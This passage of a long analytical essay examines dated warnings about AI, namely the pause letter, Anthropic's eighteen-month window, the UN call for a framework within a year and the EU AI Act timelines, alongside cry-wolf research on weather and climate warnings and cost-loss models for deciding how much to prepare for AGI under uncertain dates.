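Companies did take some weaker steps. Seven of them made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Anthropic adopted a policy in September that requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. In November, just after the six months would have ended, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where the UK government reported that participants agreed on the need for international action. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and publish plans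 for severe risks, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The letter may have contributed to these steps, but ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas.

A pause was still possible after September 2023, and people kept asking for one. In September 2026 Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all called for AI development to slow down, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The world did lose the chance to stop at the level of GPT-4, which today's models have far surpassed. That loss is serious if GPT-4 was already close to dangerous, but nothing since then shows that a pause had to begin in 2023.

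The Future of Life Institute's next major appeal, a 2025 statement, set conditions instead of a duration. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. These conditions cannot expire, though people can argue about whether they have been met.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, because "the window for proactive risk prevention is closing fast". The company wanted laws requiring AI developers to publish safety policies and risk evaluations, with some way to verify them. It preferred a federal law in the United States but thought Congress might be too slow, in which case states could pass their own laws.

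Anthropic cited test results to support its call for urgency. In a year, the best score on the SWE-bench software test had risen from about 2% to 49%. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of science questions, the best score had risen from 39% to 77%, close to human experts' 81%. But the company also wrote that, for someone seeking a chemical or biological weapon, AI's advantage over ordinary software and internet searches was still relatively small. Its evidence showed that the risk was growing, but not why governments had eighteen months to act rather than twelve or thirty.

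Anthropic came closest to explaining how it chose eighteen months when it remarked that, about a year earlier, it had warned of real risks from cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction "within 2-3 years". That warning put the danger between late 2025 and late 2026. The eighteen months ended in April 2026, in the middle of that range. If the danger had come at the early end, a law passed in the final month would have been about half a year late, even if it took effect at once. So Anthropic had not subtracted the time a law needs to work, and its window was too long by its own estimate.

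Legislators did some of what Anthropic had asked. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar one in December. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025. Congress passed nothing comparable. The company thus got roughly its second choice, since the state laws are close to what it wanted on transparency but do much less to make the frameworks strict.

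Governments could still regulate AI after April 2026, and Anthropic asked them to do more. In June it proposed giving them legal authority to block dangerous AI systems, with fines tied to a company's global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic (2026) also wanted states to keep full power to legislate unless Congress passed a strong law.

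Anthropic expected calm preparation to become impossible. It feared that governments that delayed would end up with "knee-jerk regulation" that slowed progress without preventing harm. The fear is sensible because legislators often write laws in a hurry after a disaster. By that reasoning, though, the window closes when a disaster happens rather than on a particular day in April, and Anthropic could have said so. Some readers took the date literally. In June 2026, Electe added an editor's note to its company newsletter *Anthropic Urges Proactive AI Regulation as Technology Advances* saying that the window "has now closed".

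### A global framework within a year

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most recent of the three appeals at a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026. The Express Tribune reported that he asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year". The UN's news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), quoted a milder request from the same day, that countries "begin discussions" on a framework, which they could satisfy with a single meeting. The headline of Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) made the request stronger by replacing the framework with working safeguards.

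In the speeches as reported, Guterres did not say what would become impossible after November 2027. He argued that AI must not advance faster than people's ability to control its safety. The date is best understood as a way to force a decision. His term ends in December 2026, so he will not be in office to enforce it. His co-host, the Barbadian prime minister Mia Mottley, said that "the horse has already bolted from the stables" but that governments willing to legislate could still rein in the companies.

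Countries have had less than two weeks to respond, so it is too early to judge the result. They have some institutions to build on, including a UN scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. But the AFP report in The Express Tribune calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

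Guterres has set a deadline before, with discouraging results. In 2023 he called on countries to "conclude, by 2026" a binding treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control, according to Stop Killer Robots. In a later report, he described a "strong sense that time is running out" for preventive action, according to Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. Two days before the Barbados summit, a conference in Geneva agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the conference decides by consensus, so any country can block a treaty.

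There was a reason to set that deadline, since a weapon is harder to ban once many armies own it. Activists say forces have already used such drones in some conflicts, but armies have not adopted them widely. A treaty in 2028 could still prevent much of the harm, though more governments would have to agree to give up weapons they already own.

### How a climate milestone became "12 years"

Climate campaigners have more experience than anyone working on AI with claims that the time to act is running out. Their best-known countdown began in October 2018, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. To meet that limit, carbon dioxide emissions would have to start falling well before 2030, be about 45% lower by around 2030 and reach net zero by about 2050. In Inside Climate News' *What Does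 '12 Years to Act on Climate Change' (Now 11 Years)*, Drew Shindell, a lead author on the IPCC report, explains that mid-century was the more important date. He says that without a good start in the 2020s, the world could not reach net zero by then "at a reasonable cost".

The year 2030 was thus a milestone by which countries should already have made large cuts. On the day of publication, The Guardian (2018) told readers they had "only a dozen years" to keep warming to 1.5°C. *Dire New UN Climate Change Report Says Earth Has 12 Years* (Dengler, 2018) used the same figure in its headline for the time left "to take action", which could suggest that action might begin in 2029. By August 2019, ten months later, the American senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning on "less than 11 years left" to transform the energy system if the planet was to stay healthy and habitable, although the 2030 milestone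 had applied to only one temperature target.

*12 Years to Disaster*, a critical account from the libertarian magazine *Reason*, traces the number to a different sentence, in which the IPCC wrote that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at the current rate. That range runs from 12 to 34 years after 2018. On this account, campaigners quoted only the early end of the forecast. Both explanations fit the number, and many people who repeated it probably did not know which one they meant.

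The later emissions cuts begin, the faster they have to be. If emissions stay level until cuts begin and must be 45% lower by 2030, starting in 2018 requires cuts of about 5% a year, starting in 2025 about 11%, and starting in 2028 about 26%. The task gets harder until it is impossible in practice, but no single year separates success from failure. Emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2025 than in 2018, so the world almost certainly can't meet the 2030 milestone now. Governments can still decide whether the world warms by 2°C or 3°C.

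### The argument over deadlines

Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, blamed the IPCC's report for opening the way to this rhetoric. They wanted the panel to take responsibility and challenge the deadline openly. They feared, among other political dangers, that the deadline would make people cynical. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who helped write the IPCC report, had already asked protesters to stop saying that something globally bad would happen in 2030.

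The "12 years" slogan is open to several objections. It rests on estimates, with wide margins of error, of how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before warming reaches 1.5°C. Damage also grows with every fraction of a degree, so the climate in 2031 will be much like the climate in 2029. Someone who believes disaster will begin on a set date may relax while the date is far off and give up once it has passed. A government that believes it has one last chance may also accept drastic measures it would normally reject.

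Defenders of deadlines reply that politics needs them. *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster* (Wagner and Samaras, 2019) argued that "concrete, realistic deadlines focus the mind and jump-start action". *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline* (Dierickx, 2019) objected that climate negotiations and protest movements already revolve around a temperature target, and saw no good reason to turn against it. The blog HotWhopper (2019) said it would rather be mocked because the world had not ended than blamed for letting it end. It also said that governments, not scientists, are responsible when countries miss a target, and cited research finding that near deadlines work better than distant ones.

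That last point is weaker for countries than for individuals. A student who misses an essay deadline loses marks, but nobody can punish the world's governments for missing 2030. The countdown did coincide with action: Britain made net zero by 2050 a legal duty in June 2019, and millions of people joined climate strikes that September. But nobody can tell how many strikers would have stayed at home without the countdown, and Britain's law used the IPCC's mid-century date rather than the slogan's 2030.

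Asayama and colleagues' case against "12 years", which misstated the science, is stronger than their case against deadlines in general. Shindell's version also has a date, but its message, that waiting raises the cost, will still be true in 2031.

### Dates with legal force

Unlike all of these, a date in a law changes what people must do. The EU's AI Act, which came into force in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. Companies have to manage the risks, keep records and let people oversee the system, or face fines. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices were due to start a year later.

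The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems did not start on 2 August 2026 as planned. An amendment that took effect six days earlier moved the two start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards for complying were not ready. Enforcing the duties before companies knew how to meet them would have caused its own problems, but people affected by high-risk systems will now wait up to sixteen months longer for protection.

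Lawmakers had to vote to move these dates and publish the new ones, whereas Anthropic's eighteen months ended without anyone having to announce an extension or an outcome. Legal dates can also hold, as when the same amendment's ban on AI apps that create fake nude images of real people began to apply on schedule on 2 December 2026. But companies that prepared high-risk systems for the August 2026 date spent money early, while those that bet on a delay saved it. Some of the companies that waited will presumably bet that the December 2027 date will move too.

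## What expired dates do to trust

Many people expect expired dates to make audiences doubt later warnings about AI, much as companies may now doubt the EU's deadlines. Researchers who study warnings call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy whose false alarms led villagers to ignore a real wolf. If the effect is strong, someone who wrongly warns of AGI by 2027 also makes people less likely to believe the next person's warning, even if that one is right.

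The best evidence comes from weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and people soon learn whether each was a false alarm.

### An experiment with icy roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect with a game. Over a series of trials, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads overnight. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they paid a large penalty. Before each decision they saw a forecast of the overnight low and a recommendation from a decision aid, which sometimes advised salting on nights that stayed above freezing. The rate of these false alarms varied between groups.

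Participants made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high, as the fable would suggest, and also when it was very low. This makes sense if avoiding nearly all false alarms requires giving no warning on doubtful nights, some of which turn icy. Lowering the rate slightly had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice or how well they decided.

Adding a probability to the forecast did improve both. Someone who hears only "salt the roads" and wakes to a mild morning will probably think the advice was wrong. If they had also been told there was a 30% chance of ice, they should expect a mild morning seven times in ten and would have less reason to blame the adviser. If this carries over to AI, warners who want to keep people's trust would gain more by stating their odds than by waiting until they are slightly surer. It may not, because the players faced the same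 decision many times, saw the results quickly, and had nobody lobbying them to ignore the advice.

### Three studies of tornado warnings

Tornado warnings are a harsher test of trust, because about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. A rate that high can still be reasonable, since a short time in the basement is worth it if one warning in four is followed by a tornado somewhere in the warned area. Researchers disagree about whether people in places with more false alarms are slower to take shelter.

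Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates, using a statistical model to hold other influences constant. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. The result held when they measured the false-alarm rate over different areas and periods. They estimated that a fall in the national false-alarm rate over those years had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%.

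Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, completed 804 telephone interviews with households in 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning. Fewer people reported taking any protective action in counties with higher false-alarm rates. Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys in the southeastern United States, with 4,162 participants in all, and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves.

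| Study | Data | Actual false-alarm rate | Rate as people perceived it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | US tornado casualties, 1986–2004 | One standard deviation higher: 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | 804 interviews after 17 events | 10 percentage points higher: 18% lower odds of taking action | No significant link with action |
| Lim and colleagues | Four surveys, 4,162 people | No link with action | Higher perceived rate: more likely to take action |

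The 18% comes from the coefficient that Trainor and colleagues report, −0.020 for each percentage point, since e^(−0.020 × 10) is about 0.82. If 70% of people act in one county, the predicted share is about 66% in a similar county whose false-alarm rate is 10 points higher. The same 10-point increase had a larger effect on sheltering, lowering the odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, by about 39%.

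#### Perceived and actual false alarms

The surveys suggest that most people do not follow the cry-wolf pattern of noticing false alarms, counting them and losing faith. Trainor and colleagues asked respondents how often false alarms happened in their area, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"). About 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most of the areas more than half of all warnings were false alarms. The actual rate explained less than 1% of the variation in the answers. Lim and colleagues found no correlation between perceived and actual rates, and their respondents also overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings.

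One reason may be that officials do not tell the public afterwards that a warning was a false alarm, so people have to work it out from the sky, the news and their neighbours. Respondents who trusted their local weather forecasters more also thought that false alarms were rarer. Trust may make people forgive errors, or noticing fewer errors may make them more trusting. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

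People also mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of something that then did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them suspected a lie. Some people could likewise see an expired date as an honest forecast that did not come true, and others as a deception.

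Oddly, Lim and colleagues found that people who perceived more false tornado alarms were more likely to protect themselves. This may be because people who take tornadoes seriously pay closer attention to warnings, so they notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often. If so, complaints about false alarms are not a reliable sign that people have stopped listening to warnings.

#### Why the studies disagree

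If people barely notice the false-alarm rate, it is hard to see how the rate could change what they do. They might adjust their habits without keeping count of false alarms. Or places with many false alarms might be less safe for some other reason. For example, where tornadoes are harder to detect, forecasters might issue more false alarms and also give people less time to escape. A statistical model can correct for such differences only if it includes them.

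The telephone survey is especially open to this problem. Everyone in a county has the same false-alarm rate, so the 804 interviews amount to a comparison of 17 places. The storms ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes, but the model left out storm strength, which surely affects whether people take shelter. The rate also covered the year of the storm, so a false alarm that the interviewers asked about could have raised the county's rate. Only 11% of the numbers called led to an interview, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of residents. Trainor and colleagues themselves urged "significant caution" about the result.

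The casualty study does not depend on anyone's memory, but deaths are an indirect measure of whether people listened. The four surveys sampled the most people but covered only one region, where rates may vary too little to show an effect. Earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no cry-wolf effect either, according to the review by Trainor and colleagues.

False alarms may well lead to some deaths, and the casualty figures are too large to ignore. But none of these studies found that the public had stopped responding to warnings, even though most of the warnings were false. Simmons and Sutter also found that false alarms and warning time had effects of about the same size. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms, or by reducing false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

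### Expired climate catastrophes

Climate forecasts resemble AI forecasts more closely, since both concern events that are years away and have not happened before. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University collected 79 predictions of climate-caused catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the dates had passed without the catastrophe, according to the university's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). About 43% of the predictions mentioned no uncertainty about the date. The biologist Paul Ehrlich claimed "near certainty" for some of his predictions, and Prince Charles, now King Charles III, set new dates when his old ones expired.

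In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) measured how visible a prediction was online by its number of search results, and found that predictions that mentioned uncertainty were less visible. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their predictions, while other people did so in fewer than half of theirs. The media may therefore neglect scientists because they hedge, rather than because they are scientists. As a result, the public hears most about predictions that don't mention uncertainty, which look worst when they fail.

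This work measured visibility, and nobody in it reported trusting climate science less, though people often cite it as evidence that expired dates destroy trust. Fischbeck said that he might be unwilling to take future forecasts seriously after many failures, which is a reasonable guess. The search results also don't show that certainty attracts attention, because a prince who leaves out error bars would probably get more coverage than an unknown scientist even if the prince included them.

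The press release also says the apocalypse is "always about 20 years out", because predictions made before 2000 put it an average of 22 years ahead and later ones put it an average of 21 years ahead. The averages hide a lot of variation. Only 11 of the predictions date from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 expired ones were made later and must have put the catastrophe no more than about 20 years away. Some of the other later predictions must have been for much more distant dates to bring the average up to 21. Many forecasters therefore chose dates close enough for their listeners to remember.

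Rode advises earning trust with small predictions before making big ones. Some AI forecasters, including the AI 2027 team, already publish and grade short-term predictions.

### Advisers who turn out to be wrong

Laboratory experiments can measure trust directly. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to read a volcanologist's forecast about an erupting volcano. Some read that lava was "unlikely" to travel 3.5 kilometres, others that there was a "20% likelihood" of this, and the rest saw one of these phrases with the other in brackets. Participants rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed, then learned that the lava had travelled that far and rated the expert again.

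The expert lost credibility in every group when the event happened, even though that alone does not make a 20% forecast wrong. The loss was smallest when the expert had given only the number and largest when the expert had said only "unlikely". The wording accounted for about 8% of the variation in how far credibility fell. Adding "20% likelihood" in brackets after "unlikely" protected credibility much less than giving the number alone.

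Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so people feel misled when it happens. A number directs less attention to that outcome. In a second experiment, about a flood and a forest fire, "10–30% likelihood" protected the expert's credibility as well as "20%" did. A third experiment found no significant difference between that range and a narrower one of 15–25%.

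People's ratings of the expert had little to do with what they did next. In the first experiment, the wording of the original forecast did not affect whether participants would evacuate the city when the expert repeated the forecast two years later. In the other two, participants were willing to pay more for home insurance after the disaster, mostly regardless of the wording. They seem to have learned more from the disaster than from the expert's record.

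The volcanologist, like the superforecasters who thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad so soon, had called an event unlikely before it happened. An expired date is the reverse case, and Jenkins and colleagues mention that when a "likely" event failed to happen in their earlier work, the choice between words and numbers made no difference. So their advice to use numbers is well supported for people who might issue a late warning, but not for people who might name a date too early. Participants in the road-salting experiment did see false alarms and still benefited from probabilities, which is more encouraging for the second group.

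#### Sounding sure

Jenkins and colleagues describe research in which people who did not yet know the outcome trusted precise forecasts more than vague ones, although a narrow range is less likely to contain the true answer. They also cite a study about a predicted terrorist attack, in which forecasters who had given a range of probabilities kept more credibility and attracted less blame after a wrong prediction than those who had given a single percentage. Their own experiments did not find this advantage for ranges.

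A forecast can be precise without being confident, as "exactly 20%" is. Someone who announces AGI "in 2027" is being both precise and confident, and will probably be believed more than someone who gives a ten-year range. The experiments disagree about whether that person later loses credibility if the date proves wrong. An audience that hears from each adviser only once also cannot reward the one whose odds are right. Warners therefore have an immediate reason to sound sure and face only an uncertain penalty for being wrong.

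### Officials who declared the warnings wrong

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks was then the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, called "this notion of imminent AGI" a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". Both remarks appear in an MIT Technology Review article, the opening of which Obsolete reprinted in *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

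No well-known date for AGI had expired when Sacks wrote his post. *AI 2027* had placed its rapid advance more than a year later, and even Elon Musk's date of 2025 had several months left. Sacks's full post, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), does not mention a date. He attacked the idea of a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself and leaves every rival behind. He pointed out that the leading models performed about equally well, that companies kept overtaking each other and that models were becoming more specialized.

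These observations were mostly fair, but they could not refute forecasts of a take-off in 2027, because competitors can be closely matched until one pulls ahead. Sacks partly acknowledged this by adding that "this could change".

GPT-5 had disappointed many people because it had technical bugs and Sam Altman had promised so much, including that it would feel like talking to "a PhD-level expert". But Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that it fell exactly on the existing trend in METR's graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Forecasters who rely on that trend so had little reason to revise their dates. OpenAI had oversold its product, but officials counted the disappointment against the people warning about AI.

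The officials also distrusted the warnings before GPT-5 came out. President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. People who already thought the warnings were exaggerated took GPT-5's weak launch as confirmation, and would probably have treated an expired date the same way.

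The people who had given the warnings rejected this judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo called the two men's posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI would deserve far more work even if it were 30 years away. Most of the people interviewed for the Obsolete piece had, however, moved their dates slightly later. They were right that later dates don't remove the danger, but some of them had used early dates to get officials' attention, so they had little reason to complain when officials reacted to those dates.

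#### What changed officials' minds

The administration reversed itself within nine months, though no forecast had come true. Anthropic's model Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software that the government considered it a national security risk. By May 2026, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, officials were discussing having the government review powerful models before release, an idea they had once mocked. They also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120. By then, Sacks had left his post for an advisory council.

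On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Officials were responding to something a model could already do, whether or not they held past forecasts against the people who made them. That is encouraging for warners who worry about their reputations, but less so for anyone who hopes governments will prepare before a danger is visible.

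A later order, from September 2026, is easier to misread. Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The new term has the same legal definition as the old one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*), so the order does not mean the White House thinks superintelligence has arrived.

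### What the public thinks

Public concern about AI was widespread in autumn 2026. In AP-NORC's October poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, an Our World in Data article that cites the Quinnipiac poll, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them.

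In November 2025, Sacks blamed the public's dislike of AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. This fits poorly with his claim in August that events had discredited the doomers, because if he was right about their influence, their supposed failure had done little to reduce it.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that forecasts of imminent AGI were badly wrong but influential, and that people who wanted to slow AI down ended up speeding it up. This is the opposite of the cry-wolf problem, because the harm comes from people believing the warning. An investor who hears that AGI is two years away may want to fund it. Marcus could be right, but AI companies were also promising AGI to investors, so it is hard to say how much of the investment the warnings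 caused.

The polls are good evidence that the dismissals of 2025 did not end public concern, but we can learn little from them about whether expired dates reduce trust in forecasters. Someone who worries about a job, a child's homework or a new data centre may never have heard of AI 2027, and a person can fear AI while distrusting everyone who makes dated predictions about it. To measure the effect on trust, pollsters would have to ask the same people about the same forecasters before and after a predicted date passes, and check whether they remember the date.

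### How far an AGI date resembles a storm warning

A family in a tornado-prone county may hear dozens of warnings over the years and see whether each one was right. After 40 warnings, a careful listener could tell a forecaster who is wrong half the time from one who is wrong three-quarters of the time. AGI can arrive only once, and a forecaster may name two or three dates in a career, so the listener has little to judge by except the forecaster's reputation.

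Everyone also knows that tornadoes exist, so a false alarm about one storm doesn't convince people that the danger is a myth. But an expired AGI date can persuade people that AGI will never come, or that it would be harmless, though the date was evidence about neither. Heeding a tornado warning also means spending less than an hour in a shelter, while heeding some AI warnings would mean governments holding back an entire industry. People who give up a lot for a false alarm have more reason to resent it, as Peter de Jager found when he received death threats after the New Year of 2000 passed quietly.

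These differences suggest that an expired AGI date could do more damage to trust than a false tornado warning. But a single agency issues American tornado warnings, so every false alarm counts against the same source, whereas hundreds of people have put dates on AGI, and most gave different ones. Listeners could stop trusting one forecaster and still listen to another, though they may instead blame them all, as many people blamed both the engineers and the doomsayers after Y2K.

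The larger difference is that rivals, journalists and compilers of lists announce each failure of a dated AI forecast, sometimes prematurely, as in August 2025. Most people in the tornado surveys wrongly believed that false alarms were rare, and no official was correcting them. With AI, people may instead overestimate how often warnings have been wrong.

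## How much urgency an uncertain date justifies

A government can have good reason to prepare for AGI even if it doubts every predicted date, just as it can make sense for a town to salt its roads on a night that will probably stay above freezing. How much the government should do depends on the odds, what the preparation costs, how much harm it would prevent and how long it takes to work.

### The cost-loss rule

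Meteorologists have a simple model of this decision that goes back to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives its main result in a few steps. Protection costs C whether or not the bad weather comes. Without protection, bad weather causes a loss L. If the probability of bad weather is p, going without protection costs pL on average, so protection is the cheaper choice when

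p > C / L

The ratio is often low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower should protect the crop even when the chance of rain is just over 3%, although the precaution will turn out to be unnecessary on about 97 in 100 such days.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Answering an alarm costs the village $60, because six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, while a wolf that eats three sheep costs it $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of one, so he could be wrong nearly nine times in ten and still serve the village well.

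L is only the part of the loss that protection would prevent. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025) gives the illustrative example of a crew that costs $50,000 to send out and can prevent $400,000 of ice damage, which makes the threshold 12.5%. If the crew could prevent only half as much damage, the threshold would be 25%.

The rule suits people who face the same decision many times and care only about their average costs. AGI can arrive only once, and nobody can make up for an extinction in later years. Richardson accounts for attitudes to risk by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person deciding. People who especially want to avoid ruin should usually protect themselves at a lower probability than the simple ratio gives.

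### Adding lead time

A protective measure's lead time is how long it takes from decision to effect. Suppose a government can start a measure with a three-year lead time now, at the end of 2026, or wait three years. Starting now gives protection from the end of 2029, and waiting gives it from the end of 2032. The delay does harm only if AGI arrives between those dates, because if it arrives earlier, the measure is too late either way, and if it arrives later, the measure is in time either way.

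For simplicity, suppose AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it comes. If the median date is m years away, the chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − 0.5^(t/m).

| When AGI arrives | Median 5 years away | Median 10 years away |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 34% | 19% |
| 2030 to 2032 | 22% | 15% |
| After 2032 | 44% | 66% |

The government can use the top row to judge quick measures, which could protect people during the three years before a slow measure starts to work. It can use the middle row to decide whether to start a slow measure now or in three years. In either case, it should act now if the probability in that row is higher than the extra cost of acting now divided by the loss that acting now would avoid. The cost ratios in the next table are invented, and the table assumes for now that AGI would certainly cause the loss if nobody had prepared.

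| Measure | Lead time | Extra cost / avoidable loss | Worth it if the median is 5 years away? | If it is 10 years away? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring companies to report serious AI incidents | Short | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Halting larger training runs for three years | Short | 25% | Yes | No |
| Shutting down all AI services for three years | Short | 60% | No | No |
| Setting up an agency to test AI models | 3 years | 1% | Yes | Yes |
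| Rebuilding power grids to run without AI | 3 years | 18% | Yes | No |

The date changes the decision only for the halt and the power grids. Two officials who disagree about whether AGI is five or ten years away should agree on the other three measures. If AGI has only a one-in-ten chance of causing the loss, every probability must be divided by ten, and under either date only incident reporting and the testing agency are worth adopting.

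An earlier expected date for AGI can weaken the case for starting a slow measure. The chance that AGI arrives between 2030 and 2032 is highest, at 25%, when the median arrival date is three years away. If the median is one year away, the chance falls to 11%, because AGI will probably arrive before the measure works. People who expect AGI next year should therefore put most of their effort into measures that companies and governments can take within months, rather than a treaty that would take three years.

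### When waiting is worth it

Waiting can also bring better information. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss model to someone organising an event for Saturday. Cancelling on Thursday is cheap. Cancelling on Friday costs more, but by then the organiser will have a better forecast. The expected cost of waiting is

q × C₁ + (1 − q) × r × L

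where q is the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organiser cancel, C₁ is the cost of cancelling on Friday, and r is the chance of bad weather if the organiser goes ahead after seeing that forecast. The organiser should cancel on Thursday only if that costs less than this total.

An invented AI example shows how this can change the decision. Suppose a government can pay 10 for protection now or 20 later, and protection would avoid a loss of 100 that has a 20% chance of happening. The expected loss is 20, so under the simple rule, the government should act now. But suppose next year's evidence has a one-in-four chance of raising the probability to 65%, and will otherwise lower it to 5%. If the government waits, it will buy protection only if the probability rises, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0.05 × 100 = 8.75, which is less than 10. If late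 protection costs 40 instead, the expected cost of waiting rises to 13.75 and the government should act now.

Waiting makes sense when good evidence will arrive soon and late protection will still be affordable and effective. Neither condition clearly holds for AGI. The AI 2027 team has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later, which suggests that another year of evidence may settle little. Measures that take a long time to put in place may also come too late, however much is spent on them.

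#### Costs that nobody can recover

Economists have a well-known argument for delaying spending that cannot be recovered. McDonald and Siegel, in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that it can be best to wait until an irreversible project's benefits are twice its cost. Applying that factor of two to the cost-loss rule would raise a 10% threshold to 20%.

The harm may also be irreversible, which is a reason to act early. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that in climate policy, waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point. Studies that use realistic figures mostly favour early action. Uncertainty usually delays investment, but Maoz (2008) shows in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty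 Relationship* that when a project takes long enough to build, more uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner, up to a point.

There is often a middle course between waiting and committing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) recommends that firms adopting AI run small trials, which let them learn while leaving the large decision open. Governments could similarly train inspectors, draft emergency laws and practise responding to an AI-enabled attack. These steps are cheap and easy to abandon, and they would let governments take larger measures sooner. It is less clear whether a halt to AI training counts as reversible, because a government can lift it but the company and its customers don't get the lost years back.

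### The cost of a false alarm

Warning the public also risks a cry-wolf effect if the date passes without the event. Call the cost of this F. A warning that leads people to pay C for protection is then worth giving when pL is greater than C + (1 − p)F, which can be rearranged as

p > (C + F) / (L + F)

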